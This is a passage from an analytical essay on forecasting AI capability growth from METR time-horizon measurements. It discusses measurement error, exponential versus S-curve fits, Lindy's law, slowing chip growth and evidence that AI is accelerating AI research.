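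The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. The 27-hour horizon excludes such tasks, so a forecast based on it applies most directly to projects with a clear specification and a reliable test of success. It is weaker evidence about when AI will be able to decide which projects are worth doing.

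### How precisely METR can measure long horizons

A test can measure a horizon well only if it includes many tasks shorter and longer than that horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the first task set, increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, since four attempts at a 30-hour task would take three weeks of full-time work, and some would probably fail.

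Within weeks, the revised task set was nearly too easy to measure a new model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves most of the long tasks, too few harder ones remain to show whether its horizon is slightly longer than those tasks or many times longer. If the horizon grows at the original pace, it reaches a work month in late 2026 starting from the top of that interval, or at the end of 2028 starting from the bottom.

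Estimates for individual models also changed when METR revised its task set. GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2.3 hours to 3.6, and the horizons of the two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Analysis choices affect a test's results more when models can complete most of its tasks. METR (2026) found a mistake in how it had fitted the curves, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on older ones.

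The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because many errors affect all models in the same way. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by reanalysing METR's data with more realistic errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

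An error that varies with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. METR probably found such an error when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, which comes with estimates of how long each problem takes. Horizons on that test doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. METR suspected that the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which would make weak models look weaker than they were and the line too steep. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's own data may have a similar problem, because stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. Their times would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the trend would look slower than it is. He could not test this without more data from METR.

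Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's scale represent equal progress. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, then compared this difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a much smaller gain in ability than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

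This irregularity is now well below the frontier. Near the frontier, the relationship looks close to a straight line, so the irregularity does not directly undermine a forecast that starts from 27 hours. But it shows that the horizon can grow faster without any change in underlying progress, because models reach a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder. METR has too few tasks lasting weeks to show whether there is another such range ahead, or one where difficulty rises unusually fast.

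### Reliability, messy work and inside knowledge

Someone who delegates a month of work will usually want better than even odds of success. In METR's first study, horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, though they grew at almost the same rate. Requiring 80 percent success therefore pushes back the forecast date of any milestone by 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 months at the original pace.

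METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. In 2025, messiness therefore appeared to shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. But even the messier tasks were tidier than most jobs, because they were scored automatically and rarely involved other people.

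The human times depend on who does the task. METR's testers had the right skills but had not seen the task or code before. In a small experiment with problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times, but were lower than it would expect from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, an experienced member of the team would finish a 27-hour task on METR's scale in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

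A manager who asks when AI will do a month of an employee's work is probably thinking of an employee who knows the project. Adjusting for this would raise the threshold from 167 hours to between about 800 and 3,000 hours, and delay the date by 16 to 29 months at the original pace or 8 to 15 months at the recent one. The experiment was too small to support a precise correction, but it suggests the original forecast applies to work a newcomer could do.

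### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that the gap between METR's scale and real work is even larger. He cites OpenAI's and Google's estimates of the length of company work tasks their AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate.

Naam got the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by converting a model's ECI score into the horizon METR would be expected to find, then dividing that by the company's internal figure. He also compared the internal figures with the best model available from any company on 1 September 2026. Its inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

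Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because their tasks have to be ones a computer can grade, which makes them tidier than the tasks people do at work. As evidence that the gap is widening, he reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. But four months of data from one company is very little evidence for a growth rate.

Critics have raised three objections, which Naam discusses in an addendum. One is that the companies' data may include impossible tasks, such as requests that contradict themselves or depend on a missing file. METR removes or rewrites tasks it finds to have confusing instructions or incorrect scoring, but nobody does this for ordinary work. A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This raises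 the odds of success it needs on those tasks from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so with a slope β of 1, its measured horizon is only a quarter as long. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

Impossible tasks would have to make up just over 19 percent of OpenAI's tasks to account for the whole 33-fold gap. That is conceivable, but the share would have to fall within a narrow range. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but they could explain its growth only if they are becoming more common, because a constant share would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month. Comparing horizons at 50 percent success would be a useful check, because 15 percent of impossible tasks would shorten those by only about 30 percent.

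Another objection is that the ECI is a poor stand-in for METR's own measurements, which casts some doubt on the larger ratios. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success would normally correspond to one of 107 to 160 hours at 50 percent, but the longest 50 percent horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was 27 hours. If the usual relationship between horizons at the two success rates still holds, that implies 4.5 to 6.8 hours at 80 percent, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's internal figure and 30 to 45 times Google's. Using METR's measurements instead of the ECI would therefore remove most of the 133-fold gap, but the remaining gap would be about as large as the one in Naam's comparison of the same models.

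Anthropic may also be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. That could affect his comparison with the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark results. A real-work horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's would put Anthropic's AI five doublings ahead, or about 18 months at the recent pace.

Anthropic has not published comparable data, a decision Naam criticizes. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this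 estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate describes how fast the company's models are improving, not how long a task they can complete in Anthropic's daily work.

METR's experiment with contractors suggests another explanation, that METR's measurements and the companies' are both sound but based on different people's hours. If OpenAI and Google rated tasks by how long their own staff would take, their hours are closer to maintainers' hours than to contractors'. The difference between those two groups, a factor of 5 to 18, would account for much of the gap. Impossible tasks and messier work could plausibly explain the remaining factor of about two to eight.

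### Which month-long project the forecast dates

A forecaster who accepts Naam's ratios can still use METR's trend, but has to define the milestone much more precisely. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and shows when the trend would reach a work month under three definitions of the milestone. The dates depend on two assumptions, that horizons at 80 percent success are one-fifth as long as those at 50 percent and that the 33-fold gap stays constant.

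| What AI can do | Doublings needed | At 7 months per doubling | At 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks like METR's, at 50 percent success | 2.6 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| Month-long tasks like METR's, at 80 percent success | 5.0 | October 2029 | May 2028 |
| Month-long tasks in OpenAI's own work, at 80 percent success | 10.0 | September 2032 | November 2029 |

Changing the definition of the milestone moves the date by about two years at the faster growth rate and by more than four at the slower one. Under the easiest definition, the two growth rates give dates only nine months apart. If the gap between benchmarks and real work keeps widening, the dates in the last row are too early. The forecaster should then extend the companies' internal series instead, once it is long enough to show a trend.

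Even success on OpenAI's internal tasks would not amount to doing an employee's job. Most valuable work, as the writer Benjamin Todd points out, involves finding out what needs doing, coordinating with colleagues and carrying a project through over days or weeks. In his example of having a shelf put up, someone has to decide where it should go, pick a design that suits the room, hire a contractor, agree on a price and check the result. Todd expects AI to get much better at such work as horizons reach several weeks, because a model that can manage a project that long must be able to handle many of these steps. METR's weaker results on judgement are a reason to doubt that longer horizons will automatically bring this improvement, since a model can complete a long, well-specified task without deciding what the task should be.

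AI has done some month-long projects earlier than the trend would suggest. By early 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 12 hours, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect. These projects also have unusually clear specifications, and a compiler can be tested by checking whether the programs it compiles run correctly. A single date for "AI doing a month-long software project" therefore covers some projects that AI has already done and others that may be years away.

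## Fitting the curve: how much history and what shape

AI's first month-long projects may come in 2027 or 2029, depending largely on whether horizons double every 3.6 months or every seven. METR measured both rates, using data from different periods. A forecaster therefore has to decide how far back the data should go and what kind of curve to fit to them. These decisions can matter more than errors in the data. The errors that ErnestScribbler added to the human times barely changed the doubling time, but choosing a different period can more than halve it.

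### A long record or a recent one

METR ran into this problem while developing its method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR began with nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months, which fell to about three months without the two 2023 models. METR did not trust a growth rate that depended so heavily on two models, so it added the 66 single-step tasks, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 could attempt, and extended the record back to 2019.

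A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the slope. If new models arrive at a constant rate and their measurement errors are independent, halving the record's length makes the typical error in the slope 2.8 times as large. In a random walk like Farmer and Lafond's, where shocks accumulate, the error becomes 1.4 times as large.

But a line fitted to a long record is slow to reflect a change in the growth rate. The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted average of the growth rates over the period, with the most weight on the middle. With evenly spaced data, the latest fraction *p* of the period has a weight of 3p² − 2p³. Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months for four years and then every three and a half months for two. The last two years are a third of the period but have only 26 percent of the weight, so the fitted line has a doubling time of about 5.6 months. A line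 fitted one year after the change would have given 6.3 months.

The table shows how much the choice matters for time horizons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the figures for the long run, 2024 and early 2025 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The figures for 2023 onwards and 2024 onwards are from METR's January 2026 revision of its task set. Each row starts from a horizon of one hour in March 2025.

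| Period of the data | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 | Date of a work-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run, from 2019 | 210 days | 7.5 hours | June 2029 |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 10 hours | December 2028 |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 23 hours | December 2027 |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 25 hours | November 2027 |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 47 hours | June 2027 |
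| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 117 hours | January 2027 |

Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November 2026. The long-run rate gives less than a third of that figure, the rate since 2024 gives more than four times that figure, and the rate since 2023 comes closest. This is only partly a test of forecasting, because METR calculated the rate since 2023 halfway through the 20 months and measured the 27 hours on new tasks. Still, three years of data were enough to include the speed-up without depending on just a few models.

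The November 2026 rate moves the forecast date for the month-long task from mid-2029 to mid-2027. In 2025, METR gave a similar date as an alternative to its main forecast. It wrote that the milestone would probably come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, but it had little confidence in a trend based on seven leading models.

The June 2027 date assumes that the horizon has grown at the recent rate since March 2025, which would have brought it to 47 hours by November 2026. The measured horizon grew more slowly, from one hour to 27 in those 20 months, doubling about every 4.2 months. A forecaster who expects the recent pace to continue should therefore start from the measured 27 hours, which gives September 2027.

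Fitting a short period can also make a single jump look like faster growth. METR found that OpenAI's o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Greenblatt noted that the 2025 data were consistent with a one-time jump at o3's release, followed by growth near the historical rate. A jump that doubles the horizon brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time, or seven months at the original pace, while a lasting increase in the growth rate brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years, between the long-run and recent figures.

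### A backtest with the capability index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues backtested a straight-line forecast from a deliberately difficult starting point, just before reasoning models arrived. They took the capability scores of leading models up to September 2024 and extended the trend by a year. The line slightly underestimated the scores that the best models went on to achieve, and every later model that set a new record was a reasoning model.

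The small error is encouraging, but the test covers only one year. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the full record and found that the best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. A forecast that kept the earlier slope would have fallen another 0.34 units behind each year, or about six months of progress at the new rate.

Switching to a new slope at the first sign of change would also cause errors. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported a speed-up in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. In the real data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold increase they required. They recommend treating a detected speed-up as a reason to look for other evidence.

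### Bends and faster-than-exponential growth

An exponential has two parameters, a level and a growth rate. Two joined lines on a logarithmic scale have four, because they add a second growth rate and the date the rate changes. They allow for a past change in growth, but the forecast then depends entirely on the second line, which is fitted to fewer data points. An S-curve adds a ceiling to the exponential, and a faster-than-exponential curve adds at least one parameter for the acceleration.

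METR chose the exponential in 2025 because it fitted very well with only two parameters. A straight line in hours fitted badly, as did a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. More flexible curves would have fitted at least as well as the exponential, but METR thought that with only 12 leading models as data points, such curves would probably fit noise.

METR nevertheless expects growth to become faster than exponential if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon because it could complete tasks of any length at the required success rate. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than that at some point.

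A simple model of this makes each doubling take a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less, the times add up to 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, after which the horizon is infinite. A horizon that starts at one hour reaches a work month after 38 months, compared with 52 if every doubling took seven months. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less, the horizon reaches a work month after 44 months and becomes infinite after 140. The choice between 5 and 10 percent therefore changes the date for a work month by about six months and the date for an infinite horizon by almost six years. In its note on the method's limits, METR warns that forecasts of this kind are highly sensitive to the strength of the acceleration, on which there is little data.

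Greenblatt argues that the horizon should grow much faster only after it passes a month or so, too late to affect the date of the first month-long project. He reasons that people use much the same skills for a project of several years as for one of several months, but that a project of several months takes skills that a day's or a week's work does not. An AI that has mastered tasks a few months long should therefore find much longer ones only slightly harder. In August 2025, he gave a 10 or 15 percent chance that an earlier acceleration would halve his expected doubling time of 170 days. He said the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35 percent.

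*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, fitted four shapes to the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the existing data equally well but gave different forecasts. For a horizon of 125 years, the 95 percent interval ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic.

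### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The usual equation for an S-curve is:

h = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here h is the horizon at time t, M is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where growth in hours per year stops rising and starts to fall. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the equation becomes:

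h ≈ M · e^(k(t − m)) = (M · e^(−km)) · e^(kt)

This is an ordinary exponential. From early data we can estimate k and the combined quantity in brackets, but not M and m separately. A ceiling ten times as high produces almost the same early curve if the midpoint comes ln 10/k later, which is about 23 months when the doubling time is seven months.

The S-curve equals its early exponential multiplied by 1 − h/M, where h is the horizon and M is its ceiling, so a horizon at 5 percent of its ceiling is 5 percent below the exponential. At the midpoint it is half the exponential, a difference no larger than METR's usual uncertainty about a single model. One model's score could therefore fail to show the slowdown even at the midpoint, though scores from a series of models should show it.

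Suppose the exponential part of a curve has reached five hours, roughly the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026, and doubles every seven months.

| Ceiling | Present horizon | Delay in reaching a work month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 hours | None |
| 4,000 hours | 5.0 hours | About two weeks |
| 400 hours | 4.9 hours | About five months |
| 40 hours | 4.4 hours | Never reaches it |

No existing test could reliably tell 4.4 hours from 5.0, but that difference determines whether the forecast ever reaches month-long tasks. The Bass model of product adoption has the same weakness. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-curves often fit past data impressively but usually forecast poorly unless the data extend from before the inflection point to after it. They explain that data from the growth phase contain little information about what later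 slows growth.

### The plateau forecast of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani nevertheless fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They chose the curve's ceiling, growth rate and midpoint to minimise the average squared error in the horizon itself. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which were released shortly before and after that date. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of only three to four hours.

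The result depends heavily on how error was measured. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a given factor counts the same for every model. With squared error in minutes or hours, the latest models largely determine the curve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10 percent adds about 300 squared minutes to the total error. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and a curve that puts it at 20 seconds, ten times too high, adds less than 0.1. With logarithms, the GPT-2 error would count almost 600 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error.

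Models from 2025 largely determined Ge and colleagues' curve, so they had in effect chosen a very short period. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes in seven months. That is 0.9 doublings, only slightly slower than the long-run trend. Plotted in minutes, however, the rise looks nearly straight, and the middle of an S-curve can match it. The recent horizons were also the least precise in minutes. METR's 95 percent interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

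Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base component represents what a model can do without reasoning training, and the reasoning component is zero for models without that training. Each component follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. Ge and colleagues multiply the components because reasoning helps only if the base model is capable. This time they fitted the model to successes and failures on METR's tasks instead of minimizing the squared error in the horizon. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning component. On this account, reasoning began to drive progress just as base models' improvement slowed, so the overall trend still looked exponential.

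A theorem supports the general idea. It considers k components, each an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, whose midpoints are at least two time units apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before the first midpoint, f grows roughly as e^(kx), because every component is growing exponentially. Each component stops contributing to growth as it passes its midpoint, so the overall growth rate falls by about 1 each time. After the last midpoint, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. Continued exponential growth then needs new components, which in practice means new breakthroughs.

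The theorem is correct, but it describes a different pattern from the one METR measured. The growth rate of log f is the sum of the components' growth rates, each of which can only fall, so the doubling time can only get longer. In METR's data, it got shorter after 2023. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because its second factor starts at 1 and rises as reasoning improves, but the theorem does not cover that case.

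Ge and colleagues found an average squared error of 27 for the single S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If these figures are in squared minutes, as their size suggests, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. The two-component model had an average squared error of 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials. They concede the comparison is unfair, because they fitted the curves by different criteria, some curves had more parameters, and they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

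A new measurement soon contradicted the single S-curve. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and on 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its series. The model's 12-hour horizon was at least three times the curve's implied ceiling, and even the bottom of the 95 percent interval that Cotra reported was above that ceiling. METR had already estimated a 4.8-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the paper's 15 models did not include it.

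The two-component model did better, because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 before levelling off. At the original pace, the horizon would have been about five hours by then. Both components were past their midpoints, so each factor could at most double and their product could at most quadruple, to about 20 hours. METR reported a higher figure in November, 27 hours, though it used different tasks.

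### Alexander's reply and the age of a trend

Scott Alexander replied to the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but points out that it need not do so just when someone is analyzing it. In his other cases, including the solar forecasts, experts repeatedly expected a trend to level off too soon. He writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it, as an epidemiologist can by estimating how many people are still susceptible. When nobody understands the process well enough, he suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

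He explains the rule with two geysers. A visitor who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour, because arriving at the very end of such a long wait would be a remarkable coincidence. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The same reasoning gives probabilities for how long the AI trend will last. Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so it was about seven years old in 2026. It would end by 2028 only if more than seven-ninths of its life had already passed. If an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life, the chance of that is 2/9, or 22 percent, and the chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years is one-half.

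The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend of age t lasts another s years is:

(t/(t + s))^a

Alexander's 22 percent requires a = 1, which makes the median remaining life equal to the trend's age but the mean infinite. He also states the rule as an average. For the mean remaining life to equal the trend's age, a must be 2, which raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40 percent. Alexander says he does not know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

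The rule's assumption that people observe a trend at a random point in its life is also doubtful, because they tend to study a trend after it has become impressive, which may be late. The rule also assumes that the observer knows nothing else about the trend, but forecasters know a good deal about the cost of data centres and the supply of chips.

The starting date matters even more. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and AI progress appears to have changed shape in 2024. According to Mowshowitz, METR dates the doubling of Anthropic's pace from October 2025, so the trend may have changed shape again then.

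From a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, reaching a work month would take ten more months at the recent pace. With a = 1, the rule gives a 90 percent chance that the pace lasts that long if the trend began in February 2019, 76 percent if it began in April 2024 and 57 percent if it began in October 2025. The rule does not indicate whether the next change will be a slowdown or another speed-up. It is a fair answer to someone who expects an immediate plateau and gives no reason, but its percentages are too sensitive to the starting date to be much use in a forecast.

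### Lewis on forecasts without a strong prior

Gregory Lewis, writing about exponential trends in general, agrees with Alexander that it is extremely hard to identify the inflection point in advance. But he thinks this should also make people cautious about forecasts that the trend will continue. A forecaster with no strong prior belief about whether growth will slow soon or much later has to judge this from the latest data. Each small departure from the trend could be noise or the start of a faster or slower period, so the forecast swings with each one.

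Greenblatt's forecasts show how a few new models can move a forecast first one way and then the other. In August 2025, after GPT-5 scored close to the existing trend, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 then performed well above his expectations, followed by Claude Opus 4.6. He shortened his August estimate of the doubling time for 2025 from 135 days, or about four and a half months, to roughly three and a half months. Both revisions were reasonable responses to new evidence.

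Lindy's law would give only a very loose prior. With a = 1, a seven-year-old trend has a 25 percent chance of ending within 2.3 years, a 50 percent chance within seven and a 75 percent chance within 21. If horizons started at five hours and doubled every seven months until the trend stopped, they would reach 80 hours after 2.3 years, about 20,000 hours (ten years of one person's work) after seven, and more than 300 billion hours after 21. Lewis makes the same point with a more extreme range, from a slowdown now to one that begins only when a data centre uses the whole output of a star. On a logarithmic scale, small differences in the analysis can move a forecast from one end of that range to the other.

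He guesses that the prior should weakly favour an early slowdown, with many exceptions. He thinks evidence about what drives a trend usually matters much more than any general prior, but he is unsure whether we understand AI well enough to have such evidence.

A forecaster interested only in month-long projects needs to know much less. To reach that length from 27 hours, the horizon has to double only 2.6 more times. At the recent pace, a ceiling of 1,000 hours would delay that date by less than a month, while a ceiling of 200 hours would delay it by almost nine months. The forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect, or rule out, a slowdown within the next few doublings, but doesn't need to determine whether there is a much higher ceiling.

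## Checking whether the causes of the trend have changed

To judge whether growth is about to slow, a forecaster has to examine the trend's *drivers*, the causes that keep it going, as well as the curve. A trend continues only while its drivers last or new ones replace them. For AI, these include spending on chips, better algorithms and new training methods.

### When one driver takes over from another

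Sceptics of extrapolation note that whatever drives a trend has a limit. Engineers cannot shrink transistors for ever, for example, and companies can run short of good training text. Defenders reply that sceptics are often right about the particular driver, but that in many technologies something else has then taken over and the trend has continued much as before. In those cases, what looked like one exponential was a series of S-curves, one for each driver.

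Forecasts that follow particular drivers tend to overrate obstacles, because forecasters can list the limits of known methods but can't foresee all the methods that researchers will invent. Demand for progress also continues when a method stalls, so money and researchers move to other methods.

The blogger titotal objects that nothing ensures that the next driver of growth arrives on time. A stack of S-curves can have flat stretches between rises, and the argument provides no way to estimate how long they last. AI research has had slumps, known as AI winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Defenders reply that it is unclear whether the winters interrupted any measured trend, and that they are hard to see on a graph of computer chess strength. They claim only that forecasters should give some weight to the trend continuing, not that growth will stay exactly exponential.

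How much weight an extrapolation deserves varies from trend to trend. Extending Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have produced a badly wrong forecast for the next ten years. World population once grew exponentially, but its growth rate peaked about sixty years ago, and since then the population has grown by roughly a billion people every twelve years.

OpenAI's recent history gives both sides some support. When its pretraining loss stayed nearly flat for almost three years, reasoning training kept capability scores rising, but reasoning training could have come two years later. At the recent pace, AI would reach a work-month horizon in September 2027. A two-year flat stretch starting now would delay that to September 2029.

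### Slower growth in computing power

A limit on an input shows up first in data on that input. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, doubling in under five months, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The effect on AI models comes later, because developers train on all the chips they have, not just the newest. Suppose that chip sales had grown sixfold a year for a long time, then suddenly slowed to 2.5-fold, and that no chips wore out. The installed total would still grow 3.9-fold in the first year after the slowdown, 2.9-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third. Developers then need months more to train models on the new chips and release them.

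If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a slowdown in the growth of computing power from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year reduces the growth of effective compute from 18-fold to 7.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30 percent slower. To make up for this, algorithms would have to become about seven times as efficient every year.

Capability scores show no such slowdown. Growth in the ECI sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI notes a similar speed-up, of 40 percent, in the growth of time horizons that October. So far, reasoning training has more than made up for the slower growth in chips. A forecaster who extends the recent trend is therefore relying more on better training methods than a forecaster in 2023 was.

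### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI is speeding up its own development, capability should grow faster even if spending and computing power do not. METR reported this pattern at Anthropic in November 2026. Scores on the company's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR says researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to combine it.

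If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Suppose that computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
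2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows as the square root of the work, so the amount of work must rise by a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold increase by now.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is encouragingly close to the tenfold figure. But Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

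The result also bears on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that growth in computing power has not accelerated, so extra research work would have achieved little if experiments were already a strict bottleneck. He considers that possibility ruled out but thinks the bottleneck could still appear later, in which case progress would speed up for a while and then stop accelerating.

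*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) offers a different explanation. When the best ECI score began rising faster in 2024, the speed-up came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's scores kept rising at their earlier rate. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

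dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and offers another reading. The scores fit quite well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller change in slope.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method or a larger model raises the level or the growth rate once, whereas AI that improves AI research should keep raising the growth rate as models get better. Anthropic's scores have risen along a roughly straight line since the break. One year of data is too short to reveal a gradual further increase in the growth rate, but the public scores don't show one, so a forecaster who expects it is making an additional assumption.

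Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The interview (Morris, 2026) appeared in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, roughly "DeepMind: our AI models are improving themselves". A measured index is better evidence than an interview remark, but he may have meant models that the October report did not cover. The safest conclusion is that the share of code AI writes is a poor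 sign of faster research, since that share became large at DeepMind while the index's slope stayed the same.

### Deliberate delay

A company can also slow down on purpose. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes how Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. On a chart, such a delay would look like a longer gap between models. The next model might land on the old trend line, or on a parallel line shifted later by the length of the delay.

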